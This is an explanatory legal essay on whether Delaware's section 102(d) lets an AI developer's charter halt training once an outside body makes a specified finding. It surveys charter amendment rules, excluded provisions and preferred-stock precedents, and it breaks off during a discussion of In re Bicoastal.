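# Delaware's rule on charter provisions that depend on outside facts, and what it requires of a clause halting AI training

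## Corporate charters and the idea of a clause that halts AI training

Section 102(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the statute that governs Delaware corporations, lets a company write rules into its founding document that depend on facts outside that document. The technique comes from the law of preferred stock. A company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, could use it to commit itself to stop training once an outside organization finds a specified danger. Whether that commitment would hold depends on Delaware corporate law, starting with what the founding document is and how far it binds the people who run the company.

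### The charter and its rank

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. In Delaware, founders create one by filing a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the Secretary of State. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires the charter to state the company's name, its registered office and agent in the state, the nature of its business, the stock it may issue, and the name and address of whoever files the document. The founders can describe the business in one sentence that covers any lawful activity, and they may add express limitations to it.

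The Secretary of State keeps a copy of every charter and amendment as a permanent public record, so even a person with no stake in a company can obtain them. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts how Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state the current and past charters of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. From them he learned the voting thresholds for changing the arrangements of the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board. Willison (2026) used the same documents to trace a change in the company's stated purpose. In 2021 it was to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement"; later versions replace that phrase with "long term benefit".

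The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, made the case for this openness in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc* (Laster, 2024). Drawing on the law professor Jill Fisch, Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that investors and outsiders who deal with a company should be able to learn from its charter what the company has the power to do and who can exercise that power. He also likened issuing a charter to enacting a statute, and described the charter as a contract both between the company and its stockholders and between the company and the state.

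Bylaws, the company's internal rules, rank below the charter. They may deal with almost any part of the company's affairs so long as they do not conflict with the law or the charter. Stockholders can change them, and so can the directors if the charter gives them that power. In that case, the directors could repeal a halt on AI training placed in the bylaws.

Under section 122(18) of the Delaware Code, a company may agree with its stockholders to restrict its own conduct, but nobody can enforce such a term against the company to the extent that it contradicts the charter. Contracts with suppliers and customers fall under section 124, which provides that an act is not invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. Three parties can raise the lack of power in court: a stockholder, who may ask for an order stopping the act; the company, which may sue its directors or officers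 for the resulting loss; and the state's Attorney General, who may seek to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the company. If the act is the performance of a contract, the court may set the contract aside if all the parties to it are before the court and the result is fair. The court may then compensate the other side, but not for expected profits.

If an AI developer's charter took away its power to train larger models and the company had already rented a data center to train one, the lease would not end automatically. Someone on the statutory list would have to go to court to enforce the limit. An AI safety organization or a worried member of the public is on that list only if they own stock.

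### The board's authority and its limits

Stockholders own a Delaware corporation, but section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL) puts its business and affairs under the direction of a board of directors, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. The decision to start or stop a training run therefore belongs to the board and the executives who act under it. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes section 141(a) as the central mandate of the DGCL and pairs it with the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. If an ordinary Delaware board studied a worrying safety evaluation and decided in good faith to keep training, its decision would usually be hard to challenge.

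The words "except as may be otherwise provided" in section 141(a) allow a charter to change this. Under section 102(b)(1), a charter may contain any provision "limiting and regulating the powers of the corporation, the directors, and the stockholders", as long as the provision is not contrary to Delaware law. The DGCL itself sets some limits. For example, a charter cannot make stockholders pay the company's legal fees when they sue over its internal affairs, and it cannot free directors from damages for disloyalty.

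No limit of that kind prevents a company from giving up a line of business. The DGCL expressly allows limits on a company's purposes, and a later amendment may "diminish the nature of its business or its corporate powers and purposes". A flat rule that the company shall never train an AI model above a certain size would therefore seem to be an ordinary, if unusual, use of section 102(b)(1), but making the rule conditional raises difficulties.

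Until recently, another argument for using the charter was that a serious restriction on the board could go nowhere else. In *Seavitt*, two private equity firms had a contract with the software company N-able that required their consent to actions including large acquisitions, new borrowing and a change of chief executive. Laster held that these terms violated section 141(a) because they took major decisions away from the board and were not in the charter. That argument is now much weaker. In 2024 the legislature added section 122(18), which permits contracts of this type and applies to later disputes. The Delaware Supreme Court then reversed *Moelis*, the earlier decision whose reasoning Laster had followed on this point. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the court treated such terms as voidable rather than void, so a stockholder who waits too long to object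 loses the claim.

An AI developer could now put a clause halting training in a contract with a friendly stockholder. That clause would be easier to change than one in a charter, because the two parties to a contract can usually agree to change it in private, without asking anyone else.

### Stock, and how a charter changes

Common stock is the ordinary ownership share in a company. It typically carries votes and a claim to whatever remains after the company pays its creditors and the holders of more senior stock. Preferred stock has special terms, such as the right to receive a fixed dividend, or a share of the assets if the company dissolves, before common stockholders receive anything.

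A charter can set the terms of each class of stock or authorize the board to set them later. A board with that authority adopts a resolution containing the terms and files it with the state in a certificate of designations. Under section 151(g) of the Delaware Code, the certificate amends the charter when it takes effect. Stockholders do not vote at that stage because the charter has already given the board its authority. Directors can use a certificate only to set the terms of stock, so they could not use one to repeal a general ban on training.

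Classes of stock can differ a great deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with US securities regulators before offering shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
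| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

These votes matter because of how a charter is amended. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution that sets out the proposed amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment needs a majority of all the outstanding stock entitled to vote on it, not just a majority of the votes cast. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class, that class gets a separate vote. The company then files a certificate of amendment with the state. Laster stressed that the board must act first and that stockholders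 cannot start the process themselves. The statute waives or relaxes the stockholder vote for a few routine changes, such as a new company name or certain stock splits, but none of these exceptions would cover a rule about AI training.

A company can remove a restriction from its charter by the same procedure that added it. Founders can easily adopt one at the start, because the directors or incorporators may amend the charter without a stockholder vote before the company has received any payment for stock. Keeping the restriction in place is harder, but a charter may require a larger vote than the statute does to repeal a particular provision, such as 80% of the stock. Section 242(b)(4) protects that requirement, so a bare majority cannot first remove the 80% rule and then repeal the provision.

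Under the statutory default, Anthropic's single Class F share would be enough to approve a charter amendment in the general stockholder vote, leaving aside any class vote or higher threshold in the company's charter. The board would still have to propose the amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. This offers some protection, though it may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

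### Why put a halt on training in a charter

A stop clause is a charter provision that forbids specified AI training or deployment once a trigger occurs. The trigger is an event outside the charter, such as a testing organization's finding that a model can do a particular kind of harm.

Delaware law is the natural law to study for such a clause because leading AI developers are Delaware companies. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its board must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Google's parent, Alphabet, is also a Delaware corporation, according to its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022). OpenAI is a public benefit corporation too, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports, and its operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, took that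 form in Delaware in 2025.

A stop clause could be useful even to a public benefit corporation whose charter already commits it to something like the good of humanity. The directors must balance that commitment against other interests, but the board decides how. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's structure gives the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society, and Delaware courts apply the business judgment rule to such decisions. A board could therefore continue a dangerous training run while sincerely believing that humanity was better off for it. A stop clause would remove that decision from the board's balancing.

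The more common alternative is a voluntary safety policy, in which a company announces the conditions under which it would slow down or stop. For example, on Mowshowitz's reading of its October 2026 filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will not slow frontier development on its own, and the rest of "Pacing the Frontier" would have to apply across the industry. This is one commentator's summary of a document meant for investors, but if it is right, Anthropic would seem to decide for itself when its rivals have done enough. Management can also ordinarily revise a voluntary policy without a stockholder vote or a public filing with the state.

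The clause may well be revised, because the pressure to continue training is strong. Mowshowitz also reports Anthropic's view that it will lose to competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, addresses the general problem. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure, and they propose protective charter provisions as one remedy. The chapter itself is less encouraging. It locates the danger in employees and business partners with a large stake in future profits. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days after staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

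That example shows how putting a stop clause in a charter would make a reversal slower and more visible, but not impossible. Had a charter provision been at issue, the board could not simply have changed its mind. It would have had to propose an amendment and win a stockholder vote in the open. But employees and partners who hold voting stock could help supply the votes, and a workforce that threatens to quit can put pressure on stockholders too.

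There is also a cost. A badly chosen trigger would bind the company just as firmly as a good one, and the directors could not waive it on the day it went wrong. Much therefore depends on who decides that the trigger has occurred. If the company's own executives decide, the clause adds little to a voluntary policy, so the obvious candidate is someone else, perhaps a government testing institute or an independent laboratory. In its barest form, the clause would read:

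> Once body B finds X, the corporation shall not do Y.

A reader of the public record could not tell from this sentence alone whether the company may do Y today. This raises the question of whether a charter provision may depend on someone else's finding.

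## The text of section 102(d), its history and the provisions it excludes

Since August 1, 2004, section 102(d) of Delaware law has allowed most charter provisions to depend on someone else's finding. One of its two sentences contains the rule, the exceptions and a condition, and the other defines "facts".

### The wording, phrase by phrase

Apart from the listed exceptions, section 102(d) applies to "any provision of the certificate of incorporation". This covers both provisions that every charter must contain, such as the company's purpose, and optional ones, such as limits on the directors' powers. It does not cover other documents, so a company that put its stop clause in its bylaws or a contract could not rely on section 102(d).

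Section 102(d) does not widen what a charter may contain, so adding a condition to an unlawful provision does not make it lawful. For example, the ban on charging stockholders for the company's legal fees would still invalidate a provision that applied only "if body B so determines". A stop clause therefore needs both a lawful prohibition, which can rest on the purpose clause or section 102(b)(1), and a lawful condition, which rests on section 102(d).

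The words "may be made dependent upon" do not limit the kind of dependence. An outside fact could switch a provision on or off, or set a number in it, such as the most computing power the company may use in one training run. A provision could also switch more than once. For example, a halt could start when Body B finds a danger and end when Body B later finds that the company has removed it.

In all of these cases, the effect of the charter changes without an amendment to its text, so the halt needs no board resolution, stockholder vote or new filing on the day of the finding. Without section 102(d), a company might have to amend its charter after the finding, and the directors, whom the clause is meant to restrain, would have to propose the amendment.

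The facts must be "ascertainable outside such instrument", meaning outside the charter. "Ascertainable" ordinarily means that someone can find the fact out. Section 102(d) does not define the word or specify who must be able to find the fact out, how, or how quickly. Nobody needs to know the fact when the company files the charter, because the definition of "facts" includes events, which may happen later.

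The condition requires the charter to set out "clearly and explicitly" "the manner in which such facts shall operate upon the provision". The courts decide how much detail that takes, but the explanation must be in the charter itself, even though the fact can be outside it. A company could not write "the corporation shall respond appropriately to body B's findings" in its charter and leave the explanation of the response to a policy on its website.

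Section 102(d) defines "facts" to include "the occurrence of any event", and events to include "a determination or action by any person or body", including the corporation itself. A finding therefore counts as a fact because making it is an event. On this reading, a clause that applies "once body B finds X" takes effect when B makes the finding. A court could confirm that B had made it without deciding whether B was right.

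Section 102(d) does not qualify the phrase "any person or body", so whoever makes the determination need not be expert, independent or part of a government. The legislature has restricted who may make a determination elsewhere. Under sections 152 and 157, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, a board can let another person issue shares or options, but it must fix a maximum number, a time period and a minimum price. For shares, those limits may depend on outside facts, but not on a determination by the person they bind. Section 102(d) has no such restriction. On its face, it would let an AI developer's own management decide whether the trigger for a halt had occurred, though such a clause would give the public little protection.

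The clause "Once body B finds X, the corporation shall not do Y" fits this scheme. The ban on Y is the provision, B's finding is the outside fact, and the words "once" and "shall not" state how the fact operates. The clause is therefore sound in form, but a court would still need to know what B, X and Y are.

### From stock terms to the whole charter

The rule began in 1983 as a sentence about stock. *House Bill No. 185*, chapter 112 in volume 64 of Delaware's session laws, added the sentence to section 151(a), which governs classes and series of stock. It let voting powers, preferences and other stock terms depend on facts outside the charter, or outside the board resolution that created the stock, as long as the charter or resolution stated "clearly and expressly" how those facts would operate. The act was approved on July 8, 1983, but took effect as of July 1.

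The 1983 act did not define "facts". A market interest rate on a given day would presumably have qualified, but a person's decision was a less obvious case. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 325* (1994) dealt with this by adding the present definition to section 151(a). That definition covers a determination by any person or body, including the corporation itself. The bill was approved on June 27, 1994, and took effect on July 1.

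Delaware's *Senate Bill No. 363*, approved in May 1996, then added the same definition to eight sections on mergers, including those on mergers with partnerships and limited liability companies. These sections already had a rule on outside facts, since the new definition refers back to "the preceding sentence". For section 253, which lets a parent company absorb a subsidiary by board resolution, the act supplied the whole rule. In *Seavitt*, Vice Chancellor Laster treats the change to the main merger section as the legislature's response to *Jackson v. Turnbull*, a 1994 decision against directors who had let a third party set a merger price.

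By 2004, a Delaware company could already let an outside determination control the terms of its stock or of a merger. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 272* extended the rule to the charter generally by adding section 102(d). It was approved on July 6, 2004, and took effect on August 1. The subsection's definition of "facts" repeats the 1994 wording exactly. The current text is almost the same as the original. The main change is a phrase limiting one exclusion to corporations that issue stock, which doesn't affect companies like Anthropic or Alphabet, which issue stock.

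The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2004 Amendments to Corporate Law* (2004) states that the DGCL had "long permitted" stock terms and merger agreements to depend on outside facts, and that the new act extended this ability to any charter provision outside a limited set. The summary also states that it is neither authoritative nor official policy, so it is weak evidence of what the legislature intended. But the law firm Cooley described the change similarly, telling clients in its *2004 Delaware Code Amendments* (2004) that the concept was new only for charter provisions other than stock terms.

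FindLaw's *Summary of 2004 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* says instead that section 102(d) "clarifies" that charters may contain such provisions, which could mean that they were already lawful. This would matter to someone defending a charter provision from the 1990s, but it hardly matters for a stop clause, because any AI developer would adopt one under the present text.

Section 102(d) did not replace the older section 151(a), and the two overlap. Section 102(d) excludes the classes, number and par value of shares but not other stock terms, so a voting right written into the charter falls under both sections. Only section 151(a) expressly covers terms that a board sets by resolution under authority from the charter.

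The wording also differs slightly. Section 151(a) requires the charter or resolution to set out the effect of a fact "clearly and expressly", as does the merger rule in section 251(b) (Justia, *2024 Delaware Code*, 2024), while section 102(d) uses "clearly and explicitly". The 2004 act contains no explanation for the change, and the two phrases mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English. Since the definitions of "facts" are also identical, court decisions on stock terms are probably the best available guide to section 102(d).

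A general ban on training is not a stock term, so it has to rely on section 102(d) alone. A company could instead build the halt into its stock, for example by creating a class of shares whose holders must consent to any further training once body B has made its finding. Both sections would support that design, as would the older body of law on stock, but it would stop training only while the holders withheld their consent.

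No amendment of 2025 or 2026 changes the rule. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Amendments to Delaware Corporate Laws* (2025) lists two acts that amended the DGCL that year. Senate Bill 21 changed sections 144 and 220, which concern transactions with interested insiders and access to company records, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents for 2025 Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025). The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 95* amended section 102, but only subsection (f), the ban on making stockholders pay legal fees. The ban used to cover claims about a company's internal affairs, and now also covers any other claim that a stockholder brings as a stockholder or on the company's behalf. This gives slightly more protection to a stockholder who is considering suing over a stop clause.

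The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2026 Amendments to Delaware Corporate Laws* (2026) again lists two acts. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 353* (2026) changed sections 242, 275 and 312, which cover charter amendments, dissolution and the revival of lapsed charters. The General Assembly's *House Bill No. 400* (2026) mainly concerns fees, and its changes to the DGCL begin at section 252.

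The legislature could still repeal section 102(d). According to the official synopsis of House Bill 353, the Delaware Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the members of each house for any change to the general corporation law. The legislature regularly reaches that majority, usually for technical updates.

### The provisions that cannot depend on an outside fact

Section 102(d) describes the excluded share terms in paragraph (a)(4) but identifies the other excluded provisions only by paragraph number. The table shows what each provision contains and what its exclusion means for a stop clause.

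| Paragraph of section 102 | Excluded provision | Consequence for a stop clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a)(1) | The company's name | None in practice; a finding cannot rename the company |
| (a)(2) | Its registered office and agent in Delaware | None in practice; the address for legal papers stays fixed |
| (a)(4), in part | The classes of stock, the number of shares and their par value (the lowest price at which the company may issue them) | A finding cannot create shares, for example to give a safety trust a majority |
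| (a)(5) | The name and address of whoever files the charter | None |
| (a)(6) | The first directors, if the filer's role ends on filing | A finding cannot decide who the first directors are |
| (b)(2) | A standard provision for court-approved settlements with creditors or stockholders | A finding cannot switch this provision on if a halt ruins the company |
| (b)(5) | An end date for the company's existence | A finding cannot end the company |
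| (b)(7) | Protection of directors and officers from damages | A finding can neither remove this protection nor grant it |

The 2004 act gives no reasons for the list. Officials and outsiders need to read several of the items directly from the public record, such as the company's name and where to deliver a lawsuit. The number of shares also affects the state's revenue. The franchise tax provisions in Senate Bill 95 show that Delaware prorates a company's annual tax when its authorized stock changes during the year. If the number of shares depended on an outside body's findings, the state could not calculate the tax from the charter. The statute prescribes the exact words of the provision on settlements, so a company cannot vary them.

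The exclusion for shares is easy to plan around. If founders want a safety trust to gain control of the company once body B finds X, the charter cannot provide that the finding creates a million new voting shares. But it can authorize those shares from the start, let the company issue them to the trust, and make their voting power depend on the finding, because voting power is not among the excluded provisions.

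Section 102(d) allows the purpose clause in paragraph (a)(3) and the limits on corporate and board power in paragraph (b)(1) to depend on outside facts. These are the natural places for a stop clause. Three optional provisions can also do so: the right of existing stockholders to buy new shares first, stockholders' personal liability for the company's debts, and a requirement for a larger vote than the statute requires. The liability provision would deter investors, but the voting requirement could be useful.

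Paragraph (b)(4) lets a charter require a larger vote of the stock or of the directors "for any corporate action". A charter could therefore provide that, once body B has found X, the company may start a large training run only with the consent of every director. This is milder than a ban because the company still makes the decision, and founders who would reject a ban might accept it.

A company could use the same paragraph to make a stop clause harder to repeal after a finding. The charter might require an ordinary majority of the stock for repeal before the finding and 80% afterward, when the pressure to resume training would be greatest. The wording seems to allow this, but a company that expected an unfavorable finding could repeal the clause while the lower threshold still applied. Requiring 80% at all times would avoid this problem.

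### Three clauses compared

A drafter who wanted the strongest possible response to a finding might begin with the company's existence:

> If body B determines X, the existence of the corporation shall end thirty days later.

A clause that lets a finding set the date on which the company ends fails, because paragraph (b)(5) allows a charter to limit the company's life "to a specified date", and section 102(d) does not let that date depend on an outside fact. Section 275(f), which appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 353* (2026), helps explain why the date should be fixed. A company with an end date in its charter ceases to exist on that date even if nobody files the certificate of dissolution. If a finding could set the date, lenders and customers might deal with a company that had already expired, and they could not learn this from the public record.

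The company can still dissolve in the ordinary way. As Laster explains in *Seavitt*, either the board and then a majority of the stockholders must approve the dissolution, or all the stockholders must approve it without the board. A finding by body B cannot replace those votes. The charter could perhaps require the directors to propose dissolution after the finding, but the stockholders could still refuse.

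Dissolution would be a poor way to stop AI training in any case. For at least three years after a dissolution, holders of a majority of the stock can vote to revoke it under section 311. Meanwhile, the company would be liquidating and might sell its models and computers to a competitor with no stop clause.

Another approach is to keep the company alive and put pressure on its directors:

> If body B determines X, Article Nine shall not protect any director who votes to continue training.

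Article Nine here is the provision, common in Delaware charters, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The clause fails because section 102(d) excludes paragraph (b)(7), which authorizes such protection. Including the clause could be worse than having none, because section 102(d) does not specify what happens to a protective provision with an invalid condition attached, and a court might strike out the condition and leave the directors fully protected.

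The loss is smaller than it first appears, because paragraph (b)(7) never allows a charter to protect directors who act disloyally, act in bad faith or knowingly break the law. Directors who knew of the finding and deliberately continued a training run that the charter forbade would probably struggle to show good faith. The exclusion matters more for directors who were merely careless, for instance by failing to notice that the finding covered their latest model.

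A company that wanted to expose careless directors to liability as well could leave the protection out of its charter, or write it so that it never covers a breach of the stop clause. That exception would take effect on filing, so it might fall outside the exclusion, though a court could hold that it has no effect until body B makes its finding. Either choice might make it harder to recruit directors.

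The last example changes neither the company's lifespan nor its directors' liability:

> The purpose of the corporation is to engage in any lawful activity, except that, once body B determines X, its purpose shall not include training models of type Y.

Section 102(d) permits this clause if its terms are clear enough, because the clause expressly limits the company's purpose under paragraph (a)(3), which is not on the excluded list. The drafter could also write the halt as a limit on power under paragraph (b)(1), so that after the finding the corporation has no power to train models of type Y and the directors have no authority to approve the training. A cautious drafter would probably do both, since the purpose clause defines the company's business and the limit on power applies to the people who run it. After the finding, the company would continue to exist and could still sell its existing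 models, pay its staff and do any research that did not involve training a model of type Y.

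## Preferred-stock terms that depend on outside facts

Since at least 1983, companies have issued preferred stock whose terms change with outside facts. In Delaware these terms rest mainly on section 151(a), the model for section 102(d), so they are the closest precedent for a clause halting AI training.

Other parts of section 151 also support preferred-stock terms that depend on outside facts. Under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* (2024), a company may pay preferred dividends at whatever rates and on whatever conditions its charter or certificate of designations states. It may also redeem stock, meaning buy it back on preset terms, or convert it into another class, "upon the happening of a specified event". Public companies file these documents with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so anyone can read the terms their lawyers drafted.

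### Dividends that follow a market rate

When interest rates rise, a fixed dividend compares badly with other investments and the price of the stock falls. A company can reduce this problem by letting the dividend follow a published rate. J. P. Morgan & Co., the parent of the New York bank, did so in its charter for a stock called Series A. The dividend rate for each quarter was 4.875 percentage points below the highest of three US Treasury rates: those for three-month bills, ten-year securities and twenty-year securities. It could "in no event be less than 5.00% per annum", and it could not exceed 11.50%. If T is the highest Treasury rate, in percent, the dividend rate is therefore:

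> min(11.5, max(5, T − 4.875))

Suppose the three Treasury rates are 10.42%, 12.63% and 12.88%. The company first rounds each to the nearest 0.05, which gives 10.40%, 12.65% and 12.90%. It takes the highest, 12.90%, and subtracts 4.875 to reach a dividend rate of 8.025% a year. Each share has a stated value of $100, so the dividend for the quarter is a quarter of $8.025, or about $2.01. The floor and the cap change the result when Treasury rates are very low or very high:

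| Highest Treasury rate | After subtracting 4.875 | Dividend rate | Quarterly dividend per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.00% | 3.125% | 5.00% (floor) | $1.25 |
| 12.90% | 8.025% | 8.025% | $2.01 |
| 18.00% | 13.125% | 11.50% (cap) | $2.88 |

The floor applies whenever the highest Treasury rate is below 9.875%. Treasury rates stayed below that level throughout the 1990s, so the dividend under this formula would have stayed at 5%. A badly chosen threshold can thus stop a term from varying with its outside fact, even without a charter amendment.

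The Federal Reserve Board publishes the Treasury rates, and the company calculates the new rate from them. It uses the latest weekly figures from a two-week window that closes ten days before the quarter begins. The company must publish the result in a New York newspaper before the quarter starts, and the new rate applies only to that quarter.

Much of the text deals with missing figures. If the Federal Reserve Board does not publish a rate, the company turns to another official source, then to the yields on similar securities, then to quotes from at least three securities dealers. If it still cannot determine one of the three rates, it uses the higher of the other two. If it can determine none of them, the previous quarter's dividend rate continues. These precautions were reasonable, since there was no official twenty-year rate from 1987 until late 1993.

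J. P. Morgan issued this stock before April 1983, when section 151(a) did not yet mention outside facts. The first quarter with a market-based dividend began on July 1, 1983, the day the amendment on outside facts took effect. The legislature therefore seems to have confirmed a practice companies had already begun.

A fallback can still produce an odd result when an outside fact disappears permanently. Banks around the world used LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, as a benchmark until its main US dollar versions ended in June 2023. Congress had passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act to supply a replacement rate for contracts that lacked a workable one. Wells Fargo (2023) relied on the act for its debt securities, certificates of deposit and trust preferred securities.

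Three series of Wells Fargo's preferred stock followed a different rule. Series R paid a fixed 6.625% and was due to switch in March 2024 to three-month LIBOR plus 3.69%. With LIBOR gone, Wells Fargo used the old dividend rate in place of the benchmark and listed the new rate as 6.625% plus 3.69%, or 10.315%. Three-month LIBOR was about 5.5% when it ended, so holders stood to receive roughly one percentage point more than they would have at that last LIBOR rate.

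Companies still issue stock with adjustable dividends. Two certificates from spring 2026 create "fixed rate reset" stock, whose dividend stays fixed for a period and then resets (JPMorgan Chase, 2026; Bread Financial, *Certificate of Designations of 8.875% Fixed Rate Reset Non-Cumulative Perpetual Preferred Stock*, 2026).

### Auctions and credit ratings

A company can also let investors set the dividend rate by bidding. The aircraft lessor International Lease Finance Corporation did this with its Market Auction Preferred Stock. Section 151(a) did not govern that stock because the lessor was a California company, but Delaware companies have issued stock of the same design.

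Dividend periods normally lasted seven weeks, with an auction on the business day before each one. In such an auction, investors state the lowest dividend rate at which they would buy or keep the shares. A bank acting as auction agent then finds the lowest rate at which every share on offer has a buyer, and all holders receive that rate until the next auction. A remarketing agent instead finds the rate at which it can resell the shares, without formal bidding.

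According to Saber Partners' *In the News*, a commentary from a financial advisory firm, an auction fails if any share goes unsold. The stock then normally pays a stated maximum rate until the next auction, and holders who want to sell must wait. In February 2008, auctions failed across the US market at once, and the maximum-rate term, which drafters had written for rare failures, began to set dividends on a large scale.

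In the International Lease Finance articles, the maximum was a percentage of a benchmark rate, and the percentage depended on the stock's credit rating:

| Credit rating (S&P scale) | Maximum, as a percentage of the benchmark | Maximum if the benchmark is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA− or above | 150% | 6% |
| A− to A+ | 200% | 8% |
| BBB− to BBB+ | 225% | 9% |
| Below BBB− | 275% | 11% |

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company is to pay what it owes, so the maximum dividend depended on an expert judgment, much as a stop clause might depend on an evaluator's view of a model. Moody's and S&P both rated the stock, and the lower rating counted. The maximum for each auction was based on that day's ratings, so a downgrade had no effect until the next auction, and a later upgrade could reverse that effect. If only one rating was available, that rating alone determined the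 percentage.

If an agency stopped rating the stock, the company could choose a substitute, but only with the approval of Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers. The company filed these terms again in October 2008, about five weeks after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. If it had needed a substitute then, it might have had to ask a court whether Morgan Stanley's approval was enough. The auction agent term was safer because it named Chemical Bank "or its successors" and let the board appoint another bank. It could therefore still work after Chemical merged with Chase Manhattan in 1996. A stop clause that names a testing organization needs similar wording, because such organizations are young and may merge, close or change their work.

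Some companies set the dividend rate themselves. According to Strategy's *STRC*, the dividend on the company's STRC preferred stock was 12% in July 2026 and changes monthly to encourage trading near $100 a share. Stockholders do not vote on the monthly changes, but Strategy asked them in its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) to vote on an amendment to the certificate.

### Decisions by bank and gaming regulators

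Banks issue preferred stock partly because regulators count it toward the capital a bank must hold. Their certificates commonly let the bank redeem the stock early after a "regulatory capital treatment event". This occurs when the bank determines in good faith that a new law or an official decision has created a real risk that the stock will no longer count. The bank may then redeem the stock, often within 90 days. If it makes no determination, the stock remains outstanding on its existing terms.

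Investors can accept this arrangement because, unlike an AI developer judging its own model, the bank has a reason to make the determination when the event occurs.

A casino company needs licenses, and a regulator may refuse or withdraw one because of who owns the company's shares. Section 151(b)(2) therefore lets a company redeem stock to the extent necessary to keep or recover a license that depends on the stockholders' qualifications. The company can redeem common stock as well as preferred, even if that leaves no shares with full voting powers, which section 151(b) ordinarily forbids.

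Tropicana Entertainment's *Certificate of Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation Before Payment of Capital* (2009) includes a detailed term of this kind. A stockholder becomes an "Unsuitable Person" if a gaming authority determines that they are unsuitable to own the stock, or if the authority's staff notify the stockholder that they will recommend that finding. The board can also decide, based on "reasonably verifiable information", that a stockholder is unsuitable if it thinks the stockholder is likely to endanger a license.

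From the day the authority serves notice of its determination on the company, the stockholder may not vote the shares or receive dividends. This ban lasts until people whom the authority has found suitable own the shares. Redemption ordinarily takes effect 45 days after the company sends a notice, unless the stockholder has sold the shares to a suitable person by then.

The authority may set the price. If it doesn't, the board chooses a reasonable sum, generally no higher than the market price, and the company may pay with a three-year note at 3% interest. These terms are harsh for a stockholder who disputes the finding, but the charter states them in advance.

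The board can act on its own judgment without waiting for the gaming authority to rule, so it has some discretion over which stockholders to remove.

The Tropicana charter also has a rule about directors. A new director may, with permission, serve while the New Jersey casino regulator is still checking their qualifications. If the regulator finds reasonable cause to believe the director may not be qualified, that person "will be immediately removed". Because this rule is not a stock term, it seems to need section 102(d). Like a stop clause, it allows an outside body's determination to change how the company is run without a vote of the board or the stockholders.

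### Board seats after missed payments

Preferred stockholders usually can't vote in ordinary elections of directors, but they commonly gain a vote when dividends stop. Once the company has missed the equivalent of six quarterly dividends, consecutive or not, the board grows by two seats and the preferred stockholders elect the new directors at the next opportunity. The US Treasury used this term when it bought preferred stock in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis. The extra seats end once the company has paid the missed dividends. If missed dividends do not accumulate, the seats usually end after the company has paid dividends regularly for about a year.

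This term does not depend on anyone's determination. The company has either paid the dividend or not, and the holders know if they have not received it. They do not have to show that the company was at fault or could have afforded to pay.

Two directors seldom control a board, but a certificate can give preferred stockholders more power than that. A safety trust would need such power to enforce a halt on AI training. The leading Delaware case on outside facts concerned preferred stock that gave its holder a majority of the board.

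### *In re Bicoastal Corp.*

The Delaware Supreme Court decided *In Re Bicoastal Corp* in 1991. According to Chief Justice Christie (1991), the case arose from the takeover of the Singer Company, which Bicoastal succeeded. In January 1988 Mesa Holdings, an investment partnership, agreed to provide $150 million. It lent $147.9 million of this, paid $1 million for all 1,000 shares of a junior preferred stock and spent the rest on common stock.

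Three terms protected Mesa:

- Under the charter, Bicoastal had to redeem the preferred stock for $1 million by a fixed date. If it failed to do so "for any reason", Mesa could elect a majority of the board.
- The charter also barred Bicoastal from redeeming the stock without Mesa's consent if this would violate "any covenant of the Corporation in any contract".
- The loan note barred Bicoastal from redeeming any of its stock until it had repaid the loan.

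To keep control of its board, Bicoastal therefore had to pay the $1 million redemption price and also repay the loan, on which it still owed about $73 million.

The extended redemption deadline was July 1, 1989. In May, while the federal government was suing Bicoastal for fraud over defense contracts, a federal court ordered the company not to dispose of assets outside the ordinary course of business. The court considered the redemption such a disposal, and Bicoastal missed the deadline. On November 6, Mesa gave notice that it would elect directors. Four days later, Bicoastal filed for bankruptcy, which automatically froze Mesa's right to do so.

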